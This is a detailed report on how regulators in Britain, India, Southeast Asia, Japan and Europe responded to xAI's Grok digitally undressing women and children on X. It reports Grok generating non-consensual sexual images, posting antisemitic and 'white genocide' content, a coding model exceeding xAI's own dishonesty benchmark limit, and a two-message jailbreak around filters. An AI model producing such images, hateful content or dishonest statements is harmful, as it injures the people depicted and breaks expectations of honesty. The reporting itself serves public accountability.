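Whether xAI acted "promptly" depends on the starting date. If X introduced the editing feature on 29 December, as The Independent reported, the paywall followed 11 days later and the block 16 days later. In Harrison Dupré's timeline, Musk announced the feature on 24 December, which adds five days to each interval. The block came eight months after the first press report of Grok undressing women, in May 2025.

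The November statement is also narrower than the January one. SpaceXSI says its protections are designed to refuse "explicit images of minors or real people", whereas the January block covered revealing clothing. It isn't clear whether SpaceXSI would count the bikini edits at the centre of the scandal as explicit. According to MadRobot, New Mexico's complaint says Grok answers a request for a "transparent bikini" with what looks like a real nude photograph, whatever the subject's age. The complaint uses the present tense but may equally be describing last winter. If Grok still behaves this way, the January block has failed on the platform it was written for.

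### Grok's earlier failures

The image scandal followed two other public failures. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), it also drew attention to individuals' Jewish surnames. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update.

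In both cases, by xAI's own account, someone changed the live service and the public discovered the result. Testing before release is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. X's launch of photo editing in December 2025 looks similar from the outside.

Musk's wishes may have played a part. St. Clair told The Washington Post that he often showed her messages in which he asked xAI engineers to make Grok "more 'based'", slang for bluntly indifferent to what others think. She is not a neutral source, since she has sued xAI and is in a custody dispute with Musk. CNN also reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently announced that they were leaving. Their departures don't prove that there was a disagreement, but they leave fewer people to work on safety.

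### The safety framework

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and a finished version in August. A document of this kind sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what results it will accept before releasing a model. xAI's mainly concerns two large-scale dangers: malicious use, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control over the AI itself.

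xAI soon exceeded one of its August limits, a maximum dishonesty rate of 50% on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will state things that contradict what it otherwise treats as true. A week after setting the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a rate of 71.9%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the 50% limit itself "comically bad" and points out that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking it. xAI's explanation was that the model was less capable than Grok 4 of dangerous work and that few people would use it as a general assistant. That explanation is reasonable for the risk of deceiving the public but weak for the risk of losing control of the model, because a coding model acts on files and systems with less supervision than a chatbot gets.

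xAI (2025) last updated the framework on 30 December, while requests to undress people were multiplying on X. The new version states that it complies with California's law on frontier AI and that it covers "significant risks, including catastrophic risks". A company could follow such a framework to the letter and still release a tool that puts strangers in bikinis, because frameworks like this grew out of fears of mass casualties.

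Tests of Grok's language models have had mixed results. In 2025, an outside red-teaming company found that Grok 4 was "not suitable for enterprises" unless the customer added substantial security instructions, according to CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake*. By April 2026, xAI's own tests showed Grok 4.20 refusing almost all harmful requests in chat, even when testers tried to trick it, according to the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Outside evaluators also examined an early version of the model, focusing on catastrophic risk.

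That partly answers Oregon's complaint about independent evaluation, but the testing covered only a model released after the scandal and focused on other dangers. The jailbreak test also used single messages, whereas the trick from before Christmas required two messages.

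## What is Ofcom investigating, and why does the case leave out Grok's maker?

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is investigating whether XIUC, the company that provides X in the UK, did enough to protect people there from illegal images, including those that Grok posted. It is acting under the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The case leaves out xAI, which makes Grok, because the Act mainly regulates what users share with one another and gives Ofcom little power over a chatbot that makes an image for one person. Nearly eleven months after opening the case, Ofcom has not accused XIUC of a breach.

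### The first ten days

Ofcom (2026) said it had contacted X on 5 January and given the company until 9 January to explain how it was protecting UK users. X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January after assessing the evidence. xAI also replied on 9 January, and Ofcom asked for more detail while considering whether the Act applied to xAI.

According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), Ofcom was dissatisfied with X's reply. That is a reasonable guess, but Ofcom didn't say so in its announcement.

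Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that when the BBC asked X about the investigation, the company pointed to its earlier warning that users who make illegal content with Grok will face consequences. This is a weak defence under the Online Safety Act, which gives platforms their own duties, so XIUC may have failed to guard against a crime that a user may have committed.

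On 15 January, the day after X announced its block on bikini edits, Ofcom called the change "a welcome development" but kept the case open to establish what had gone wrong. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had already told the regulator to be quick. Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X* quoted her as saying that the public and the victims "will not accept any delay".

### What XIUC had to do

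Ofcom judges whether the company took appropriate steps and leaves decisions about individual posts to the platform, so an illegal image on X does not by itself prove a breach. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), sets out the duties the regulator examined first.

Since March 2025, XIUC has had to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that people in the UK will come across illegal content on X. It must update the assessment before making any significant change to the service, and the photo-editing feature that X launched in late December looks like such a change. The update requirement may be the easiest point to test, because Ofcom only has to check whether XIUC updated its assessment before the launch, though it could still find an updated version inadequate.

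Outsiders can't check whether X has submitted its assessment to Ofcom. In *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply dated 4 February, the regulator refused to say, because the law bars it from disclosing what it learns about a business in this way. Platforms must submit their assessments only when Ofcom asks for them. Ofcom did confirm that it had not penalised X for failing to complete one.

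XIUC must also take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. It must swiftly remove such content once it becomes aware of it. The ease of tagging @Grok under a stranger's photograph is likely to count against the company on prevention. Whether it met its removal duty depends largely on when X knew about each image, which only its own records can show.

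Users must be able to report illegal content easily, and XIUC has to act on their complaints. The company also has to consider users' privacy.

Separate duties, in force since July 2025, protect children from harmful material. XIUC must assess the risks to children who use X and must use highly effective age checks to keep them away from pornography.

### The investigation so far

In the week after opening the case, Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. Ofcom can fine a company solely for answering such a request late, incompletely or inaccurately. On 17 February it announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X. Ofcom's researchers were to test the service in February and March using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom's case page gives no results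 from the audit.

In May, X made commitments to Ofcom on hate and terrorist content. These are separate from the Grok investigation, according to *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026).

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the Grok case. It had found that users who had not proved they were adults could, in certain circumstances, still open pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age check. When Ofcom raised this, XIUC changed its systems immediately. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about XIUC's duties to assess risks to children, to protect them from harmful content, and to handle reports and complaints about such content.

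Ofcom said it set these duties aside because the fault had been fixed, and that concentrating on illegal content would help it make timely progress. It also noted that the fault had occurred only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. The decision does not clear XIUC, because Ofcom made no findings on those duties and said it might return to them if new information came to light.

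The case still covers sexual images *of* children. The duties Ofcom set aside protect children as viewers, but child sexual abuse material is illegal whoever sees it, so Ofcom is still examining how X handles it.

On its case page, Ofcom says it is still gathering evidence and examining whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that XIUC broke the law. A decision is therefore probably further away than The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) suggests. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* described the October announcement as the start of a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties.

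Ofcom also said in October that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. In early December, the case page still listed the investigation as open, with no update after 14 October and no provisional notice against XIUC.

### What has to happen before a fine or a block

| Step | What Ofcom or the court needs |
|---|---|
| Provisional notice of contravention | Evidence that gives Ofcom reasonable grounds to believe XIUC has failed in a duty |
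| XIUC's response | A full opportunity for the company to answer the findings and the evidence behind them |
| Final decision | A conclusion by Ofcom, after considering the response, that XIUC broke the law |
| Fine, or an order to take specific steps | A breach established in the final decision |
| Court order against the service | Serious and continuing non-compliance, and a court's view that the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK |

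Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. With a court order, which can be temporary, Ofcom could also make payment companies or advertisers stop dealing with X, or make internet providers block it in the UK.

The changes X made in January matter much more for a block than for a fine. Ofcom is asking whether XIUC "has failed/is failing", so it can fine the company for a past breach even if the company has since fixed it. A block requires a continuing problem, so Ofcom would struggle to justify one if X's filters now work reasonably well, whatever happened over the new year.

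Ofcom may not have to wait for a final decision before seeking a block. It told the provider of a suicide forum that, if the breach continued, it was prepared to go to court soon after the deadline for responding to its provisional findings. But X is a much larger service with many lawful uses, and Ofcom has said it is unlikely to seek blocks routinely because of their effect on free expression. A fine is therefore the more realistic risk for XIUC.

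### The charge of censorship

Musk has accused the British authorities of looking for an excuse to censor X. Ofcom answered in its announcement of the investigation that it is "not a censor" and does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove. It added that the Act protects people in the UK, and that X can restrict content there while leaving it visible elsewhere.

Ofcom describes the system correctly, but that doesn't fully answer the objection. A platform that faces a large fine for removing too little has a reason to remove lawful posts too, even if no official identifies a specific post. Woodhouse (2026) records in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that some critics consider the Act a threat to free expression and privacy, while others want it strengthened to deal with AI. Simmons & Simmons note that critics also accuse Ofcom of eroding American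 free-speech law when it enforces the Act against US companies, and that a US court is hearing a challenge on that point in another case.

The charge is weaker in this investigation than it might be elsewhere, because the remaining case concerns illegal content, chiefly CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, rather than opinions.

### Why xAI is outside the case

In a statement on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said the Act covers three main kinds of service: services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. The Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search the web or several databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography.

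Grok can generate pornography, so the Act covers it at least in part. But even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot makes. It generally covers an image created without an internet search only if users can share the image with other users of the service or if the image is pornographic. If it is pornographic, the provider has to keep children from seeing it.

Suppose someone asks Grok to put a woman in a transparent bikini. If he tags @Grok on X, the picture appears in a public thread and XIUC's duties on illegal content apply, even though software made the image. If he uses the Grok app and keeps the picture to himself, Ofcom has no general power to act over its creation, even if the picture is illegal. XIUC's duties begin only if he later posts it on X. If the picture counts as pornography, xAI must check that he is an adult, but an age check doesn't protect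 the woman, who didn't consent to the picture.

Ofcom therefore said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by the standalone Grok service. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, summarised this as a ruling that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction in this case. But Ofcom was still demanding answers from xAI and considering a separate investigation into whether the company used adequate age checks for pornography. It does not appear to have opened that investigation.

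Making and sharing images seem hard to separate in Grok's case. Simmons & Simmons quote Ofcom's guidance that a chatbot becomes a user-to-user service if it lets people share its output with other users. In January, outsiders could open some of the images on Grok's website, and in June people were posting links on X to sexual deepfakes on the site. Ofcom did not explain in its February statement how it treated such links.

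The law firm Macfarlanes complains in *X marks the spot* that the gap "lets the image generator escape scrutiny while the distribution platform takes the heat". This is a broadly fair description of the Online Safety Act. Ofcom has the least power over the website and app, where researchers found the most explicit material. But other law still applies to xAI, and the Labour MP Jess Asato is suing the company in the High Court (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*).

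### The Information Commissioner's case

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, can investigate xAI directly. It contacted both companies on 7 January and opened formal investigations into XIUC and X.AI LLC on 3 February, the day Ofcom explained why it could not do the same. (Macfarlanes writes that both regulators announced investigations into X and xAI that day. Ofcom's was already three weeks old and covered only X.)

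Data protection law applies to any organisation that uses personal data, including photographs of identifiable people. It applies whether or not anyone shared the altered picture. The ICO (2026) said it would examine whether the companies had used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built adequate safeguards into Grok. It is looking at how they developed and released Grok.

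Macfarlanes consider this "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path", and they are probably right. The companies may well reply, as they have elsewhere, that users chose what to do with the photographs. That would be a better defence of a particular image than of Grok's design, which the companies chose themselves.

The ICO must give the companies a chance to respond before it decides whether they broke the law. It can then fine them or issue an enforcement notice ordering them to change how they handle personal data. Such a notice could be more useful than a fine to people whose photographs strangers upload to the Grok app.

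When it opened the case, the ICO said it had not reached a view on whether there was enough evidence of a breach and would not comment further while it investigated. The investigations were still under way in late March, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026), and the ICO does not appear to have announced any findings since.

### New crimes and a 48-hour rule

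During the January surge, it was already a crime in the UK to share an intimate image of someone without consent, or to possess a sexual image of a child, including an AI-made one. No offence then in force covered making a fake intimate image of an adult. Creating or requesting such an image became a crime on 6 February, so the new offence does not apply to people who prompted Grok over the new year.

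The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, goes further by requiring platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of receiving a valid report that it was shared without consent. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the Act also makes creating and requesting fake intimate images "priority offences", so platforms must work to prevent them as well as respond to them. The time limit gives victims a definite deadline to enforce, but during the surge a picture could spread widely in an afternoon.

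The same Act makes it a crime for companies or individuals to make or supply tools for generating CSAM or fake intimate images, but it is doubtful that either offence could apply to Grok. According to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the CSAM offence targets AI models "optimised" to create such material, which does not describe a general-purpose image tool. The offence for fake intimate images is aimed at "nudification" apps. Prosecutors might have a better argument under that offence, but they would still have to show that a law written mainly for products with a single, unlawful use also covers a product with many lawful uses.

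Ofcom has also been tightening its codes of practice, which describe measures platforms can take to meet their duties. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. On 16 November the online safety minister, Ian Murray, laid further changes before Parliament. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) explains that the codes recommend "hash matching", which compares uploads with a database of known illegal images. Hash matching cannot catch an image Grok has just made, because it is not yet in the database. The changes therefore also recommend technology that looks for previously unidentified CSAM, and bans for users who generate or share such material.

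### The chatbot gap

On 16 February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content, as DW reported. The Crime and Policing Act lets a minister impose those rules later, rather than imposing them itself, through a new section 216A of the Online Safety Act.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes a power that lets ministers write regulations for chatbots that rely only on their own model and have no sharing features. Ministers can give these services duties like those platforms already have, exempt some services, and give Ofcom the powers to enforce the rules. The regulations can also cover a foreign service that people in the UK can use, if there are reasonable grounds to believe its illegal AI content poses a material risk of significant harm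 to them. That would allow Ofcom to act against xAI in the United States. The government said it would consult first, and Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect.

The government argued that it could not copy the existing duties across because chatbots work too differently from social networks, and that it did not yet have the evidence to write detailed new ones. Many members of the House of Lords were unconvinced and voted on 18 March to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act.

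When the bill returned to the Lords on 16 April, Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, said she had "been met with process, not action". Her main concern was chatbots that groom and coerce children, but the complaint also applies to image tools. Lord Hanson, the minister, replied that he shared her aim of protecting children, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records. Another peer objected that the power was too open-ended because it lets a minister rewrite an Act of Parliament through regulations.

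Events so far support the criticism about delay. The government does not appear to have made any regulations under section 216A in the seven months since the bill became law, so Ofcom still largely cannot act against the private creation of illegal images in the Grok app. The government must publish a progress report by the end of December.

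## What did X promise India, and what did other Asian governments get by blocking Grok?

According to government officials, X promised India in January 2026 that it would follow Indian law and stop allowing obscene images. Neither side seems to have published the promise. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, then restored access after five to 22 days in return for assurances. The Philippines got the most specific promise, and Indonesia set the clearest conditions. None of these governments appears to have published evidence that Grok changed as promised.

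### India's notice to X

On 1 January Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition member of India's parliament, wrote to the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, to complain that men were using fake accounts to post women's photographs and asking Grok to "minimise their clothing". She said men were also making these requests about photographs that women had posted themselves. She blamed Grok as well as the men, because it was fulfilling the requests.

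The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology wrote to X's chief compliance officer in India the next day. ANI's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content* quotes the letter at length. The ministry called Grok a service "developed by you" and demanded answers from X about both the platform and Grok, whereas Ofcom would later have to distinguish X from Grok's maker. The ministry told X to remove unlawful content without damaging the evidence, punish the users responsible, and review how Grok processes prompts, handles images and generates its output.

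X had 72 hours to tell the ministry what technical changes it had made or planned for Grok, what it had done about particular posts and accounts, what part its compliance officer had played, and how it would meet its legal duty to report offences. The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology Orders X to Remove Obscene Content* (2026) adds that the ministry threatened consequences for X's "responsible officers" as well as the company. X asked for two more days, and the ministry agreed, according to Sinha's *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy* (2026).

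### What X told the ministry

X replied on 7 January that it respected Indian law and that India was a big market for it, and it described its policies for taking down non-consensual sexual images. It did not say what it had taken down or how it would prevent a repeat. Government sources quoted in PTI's *Reply not adequate* (2026) called the answer neither "an eyewash nor defiant, but certainly not adequate".

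X responded mainly by citing its rules for users, although the ministry had asked mainly about Grok itself. Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* reported that the ministry then asked X for clearer details of how it would prevent misuse of Grok.

On 11 January officials said that X had accepted its mistake, would comply with Indian law and would not allow obscene imagery in future. They said it had blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. Deccan Herald's *Grok AI obscene content* and IANS's *X accepts 'mistake', will work as per Indian laws* both attribute these figures to unnamed government sources, so the second report adds little confirmation. The figures are probably what X told the ministry, and nobody outside seems to have checked them.

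Even if the figures are exact, they are small compared with Grok's worldwide output. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate implies that Grok posted 3,500 sexualized images about every 18 minutes during the surge. Nobody has published India's share of those images. It is also unclear whether "blocked" means that X deleted the posts or only hid them from users in India.

X had not commented publicly on its submission when PTI reported on it, and its later undertaking is known only through officials. The ministry does not appear to have published X's report, named anyone to check it, or said whether X ever supplied the missing technical details. Saying it "will comply with Indian law" commits X to nothing new, because the law already applied.

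### What gave the notice force

The letter's main threat was that X could lose its protection under section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. A platform can lose this protection by neglecting the duties of care in the Act and its rules, or by failing to act once told about unlawful content. The letter did not impose a fine.

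The ministry wrote that such a failure "shall result in" the loss of the exemption, which makes the loss sound automatic. Government sources told PTI, however, that the question arises when someone takes a case to court. X could no longer say there that it had not known, because it had received the notice.

X may have less protection to lose than the notice implies. PTI's sources said the immunity belongs to intermediaries such as X, not to Grok as such. The Hans India's *X blocks 3,500 posts, deletes 600 accounts* also reports that officials believe Grok cannot be treated as a neutral platform feature. If an Indian court agreed, X could be liable for a picture Grok made even if X had met every deadline in the letter. No Indian court appears to have decided this in a case about Grok.

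Sinha found the ministry's tone restrained by its own standards, since it had sent law enforcement officers to deliver notices in an earlier dispute. He linked the change to the Trump administration's hostility to regulating AI and online content, and to Musk's political connections. That is plausible, though X's partial cooperation may also have given the ministry less reason to escalate.

### India's new rules on AI-made content

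India amended its IT rules in February 2026, with effect from the 20th of that month. A platform that offers a tool for making synthetic images must now use technical measures to stop people creating unlawful ones, including CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. It must also label the lawful ones as AI-made. (An earlier version, which Sinha describes, would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the picture.)

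The first of these duties matters most for Grok, because it applies before an image exists. In January the ministry had to rely on general duties of care when it asked X to review Grok's design. Labeling an image as machine-made does much less for the woman in it, because she is still shown undressed to strangers.

The amendments also cut the time platforms have to obey a removal order from a court or the government from 36 hours to three. For complaints about nude or sexual images, the limit fell from 24 hours to two, compared with 48 in Britain. Limits this short would have helped during the January surge, but they leave platforms little time to judge whether a complaint is justified.

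### Later disputes, and Starlink

India's later disputes with X have been about censorship rather than Grok. In August Musk said X would show users which government had demanded a removal and why. The New Indian Express' *X will have to comply with Indian law* (2026) reported an IT ministry official's response that X "will have to comply with Indian law" and that the government keeps blocking orders under section 69A of the Act confidential. On 2 December the ministry moved some way towards Musk's position by advising all platforms to share takedown notices, but not section 69A orders, with the users affected, Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported.

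SpaceX also has its satellite internet service, Starlink, at stake in India. Starlink has held an Indian licence since June 2025 but still could not sell connections there in late October 2026, according to Patel (2026), in *Musk's outbursts explained*. No public evidence shows that the Grok affair contributed to the delay.

The Week (2026) cites a June Bloomberg report that Indian security agencies were withholding final clearance from Starlink because of worries about its terminals and the conflict in Iran. Starlink denied that it was stuck and described its talks with the government as "active and productive".

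On 7 October Musk offered another explanation, that "certain oligarchs" were blocking Starlink to protect their monopoly. The communications ministry called this baseless the next day. In a statement reported in IANS's *Govt refutes Musk's remarks, says India's regulatory framework 'fair and non-discriminatory'* (2026), the ministry said that all three satellite licensees were at broadly the same stage and still undergoing security assessment. It did not mention Grok. If Starlink's two rivals are also waiting, Grok is unlikely to be the cause of the delay, since neither of them owns it.

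Starlink says it has already met the security conditions and demonstrated its compliance to more than 30 Indian officials in October 2025, two months before the image scandal (Hindustan Times, *Starlink pushes back on India ‘myths’, says it met all security conditions*, 4 December 2026).

One Indian think tank connects Starlink to xAI, but through customers' data rather than the images. Takshashila Institution's *Starlink and Risks for India* (2026) points out that Starlink changed its privacy policy on 15 January to allow the use of customer data, including location and some communications, to train AI models unless customers opt out. SpaceX bought xAI about two weeks later. A security agency could reasonably ask about that, but the paper gives the think tank's own view of the risks, not the government's reasons for the delay.

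### The three blocks

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights", according to VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*. Her ministry used a 2020 regulation on private online services, which let it act without first going to court.

Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, cited repeated misuse of Grok to make obscene and non-consensual images, some of them of children. It said this broke Malaysian law (Wong, 2026, *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*), though the press reports do not name a specific provision. The regulator also appointed solicitors to begin "legal proceedings" against X and xAI without explaining what those would involve (The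 Sun Malaysia, 2026, *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot*), and no case appears to have followed.

The Philippines acted on 16 January, citing its laws on child pornography and cybercrime. Its telecoms regulator blocked Grok nationwide within 24 hours of the government's request.

| Country | Blocked | Legal ground | What the company offered | How access returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
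| Indonesia | 10 January to 1 February | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, on private online services | A letter describing technical safeguards, limits on some features and stricter enforcement | Conditionally, with continued testing and the option of a new block |
| Malaysia | 11 to 23 January | Malaysian law, with no provision named in the reports | Confirmation that it had added safeguards, and an assurance that nobody could use Grok to make sexual content | After a meeting with X, subject to monitoring |
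| Philippines | 16 to 21 January | Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009 and Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 | A pledge to disable image manipulation and exclude pornography | After a technical review by several agencies, subject to monitoring |

All three governments blocked Grok but not X, so people there could still see pictures that someone abroad had made with Grok and posted on X.

Malaysia ended its block two days after officials met X's representatives. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying X "has confirmed" the safeguards were in place, a weaker claim than saying the regulator had tested them. Communications minister Fahmi Fadzil had told parliament the day before that X had assured his government that Grok could not be misused to create pornographic or sexual content. He also said the regulator had received 17 complaints,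 according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026).

That was a very strong assurance, but three days after the block ended, Grok still digitally undressed a reporter in the CBS test. Although CBS did not test from Malaysia, the result showed that X had not fixed the problem everywhere.

xAI's pledge to the Philippines was the most concrete. The company would disable the image and content manipulation features that people could use to make deepfakes, and would exclude all pornography, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). The country's cybercrime agency described the pledge more broadly, saying in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) that the platform would "no longer use any content manipulation". Taken literally, that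 rules out editing any photograph, which goes much further than X's block of 14 January.

The wording is the agency's, and xAI may have promised something narrower. The order of events is also somewhat uncertain. Darang (2026), in *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions*, says the government lifted the ban on 21 January after the company had made its corrections. But Manila Bulletin reported the same day that the two sides were still expected to meet to settle the terms and timetable for Grok's return.

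Indonesia waited longest to restore access to Grok and kept the most control. X Corp sent the minister a letter listing its measures, which MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) summarises as stronger safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter policies and procedures for responding to incidents. The summary names no specific change that a user could look for. An official quoted in ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". The ministry said it would verify the measures, keep testing them and block Grok again if necessary, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok*.

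Access returned on 1 February, the day before SpaceX bought xAI. SpaceX took over companies that had already made promises to four Asian governments. It later told investors that it could lose markets because of restrictions on Grok.

### Japan's request

Japan asked for improvements without blocking Grok. Its Cabinet Office met representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and gave them written questions. A week later the minister responsible for AI, Kimi Onoda, said the company had not answered, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). She said the government would consider "all possible options, including legal measures" if nothing improved.

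Bernama reported that Japan might issue guidance to X under its 2025 AI law, which has no penalties for companies that ignore the guidance. Parliament wrote the law mainly to encourage AI, as suggested by its full name, which begins "Act on Promotion of Research and Development" (Cabinet Office of Japan, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, 2026). Japan does not appear to have announced any guidance to X or any reply from the company.

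### Which approach worked best?

Blocking Grok seems to have got the company's attention fastest. The Philippine agency said that Grok's side had "reached out" to it, and the dispute there lasted five days. X also took five days to answer India, which was threatening X's legal protection, but the ministry rejected the reply. Japan threatened little and had heard nothing after a week. Five countries with very different markets are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if X was responding to the consequences of staying silent.

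It is much harder to credit any of these governments with a change in Grok itself. The paywall of 9 January came before any country had blocked Grok. The restriction of 14 January came after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked it, but also after Ofcom had opened its investigation and on the day California announced one. The Philippines blocked Grok after both changes, so its block cannot have caused either.

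The Philippine pledge is the easiest to check because anyone in Manila could upload a photograph and ask Grok to alter it. If Grok complied, that would break the broad version of the pledge. Indonesia could more easily enforce what it was promised, because it restored access on conditions and said it would keep testing. A pledge as easy to check as the Philippine one, combined with Indonesia's conditions and testing, would have been stronger than either arrangement.

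India asked the best questions, because a published answer to its notice would have shown outsiders what X had changed in Grok, when, and who was responsible. American states are now trying to establish much of this in court.

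## What are the EU, France, Ireland and Canada pursuing?

Canada's privacy commissioner and a Dutch court have ruled against the companies behind Grok, while the EU, Ireland and France are still investigating. The commissioner found in June 2026 that X Corp. and xAI had broken privacy law, but he cannot fine them. The Dutch court banned Grok in March from digitally undressing people who live in the Netherlands, with penalties of up to €30 million. The European Commission and Ireland's data protection regulator are examining whether X considered the dangers before it let Grok alter photographs. French prosecutors want judges to place Elon Musk under formal investigation. None of these authorities appears to have named SpaceX as a target.

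| Authority | Who it is pursuing | Law | What is at issue | Their answer | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | X | Digital Services Act | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | No detailed answer in public | Open since 26 January |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | XIUC | GDPR | Whether X handled people's photographs lawfully and built in protection | No detailed answer in public | Open since February, with no decision announced |
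| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | X Corp. and X.AI LLC | Federal privacy law | Sexualized images made without consent | Users are responsible, and the safeguards are reasonable | Breach found in June, with follow-up due |
| Amsterdam District Court | X.AI LLC, X Corp. and XIUC | Dutch civil proceedings | Undressing of people in the Netherlands, and CSAM | Nobody can rule out all abuse, and malicious users are to blame | Ban issued in March, with no appeal or penalty reported |
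| Paris prosecutor and investigating judges | X.AI Holdings Corp., X Corp., "X AI", Musk and Linda Yaccarino | French criminal law | Complicity in CSAM offences, sexual deepfakes, Holocaust denial and data offences | The case is baseless and political | With the judges since May |

### The European Commission's case

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X had to assess and reduce the risks of building Grok into its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being. X also had to send the Commission a separate risk report before launching any Grok feature with a "critical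 impact" on those risks.

The Commission pursued X because it had little direct power over Grok. According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the EU's AI Act was not yet fully in force, so the Commission relied on Grok's close connection to X. Ofcom also had to approach Grok through X, but the European duty is broader in that harm to well-being counts as a risk even where a particular bikini edit is legal.

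X might argue that the "edit image" button of late December only made an existing function easier to reach, but then the separate report would have been due even earlier, in the spring of 2025. The @Grok account had been able to make images since March 2025 and to edit them since about April, according to the Canadian findings discussed below. Journalists were already reporting in May that Grok undressed women.

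X has published three annual risk reports under the Act, and none of them mentions Grok as a risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. In one report, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item".

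This evidence is damaging because it comes from X's own documents. It doesn't show whether X sent the Commission a separate, unpublished report before a launch, but heise online reported that X had not assessed the risks before integrating Grok.

Vergnolle sees the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce the Act at all, particularly when the US administration is pressing it to hold back. She asks what the EU will do about more contested harms if it cannot act over CSAM.

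On 3 December she still wrote about the investigation as undecided. The Commission does not appear to have issued preliminary findings, ordered interim measures or accepted binding commitments from X over Grok. Preliminary findings set out the breaches the Commission thinks it can prove. The company can then read the file and reply before any final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

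The same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings in a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Those proceedings began in April 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in the second half of 2028. One case is a poor guide, though, and the Commission had begun questioning X about Grok before it opened the Grok case. IT-Online reported that it sent X questions on 19 September 2025, partly about the chatbot's antisemitic posts.

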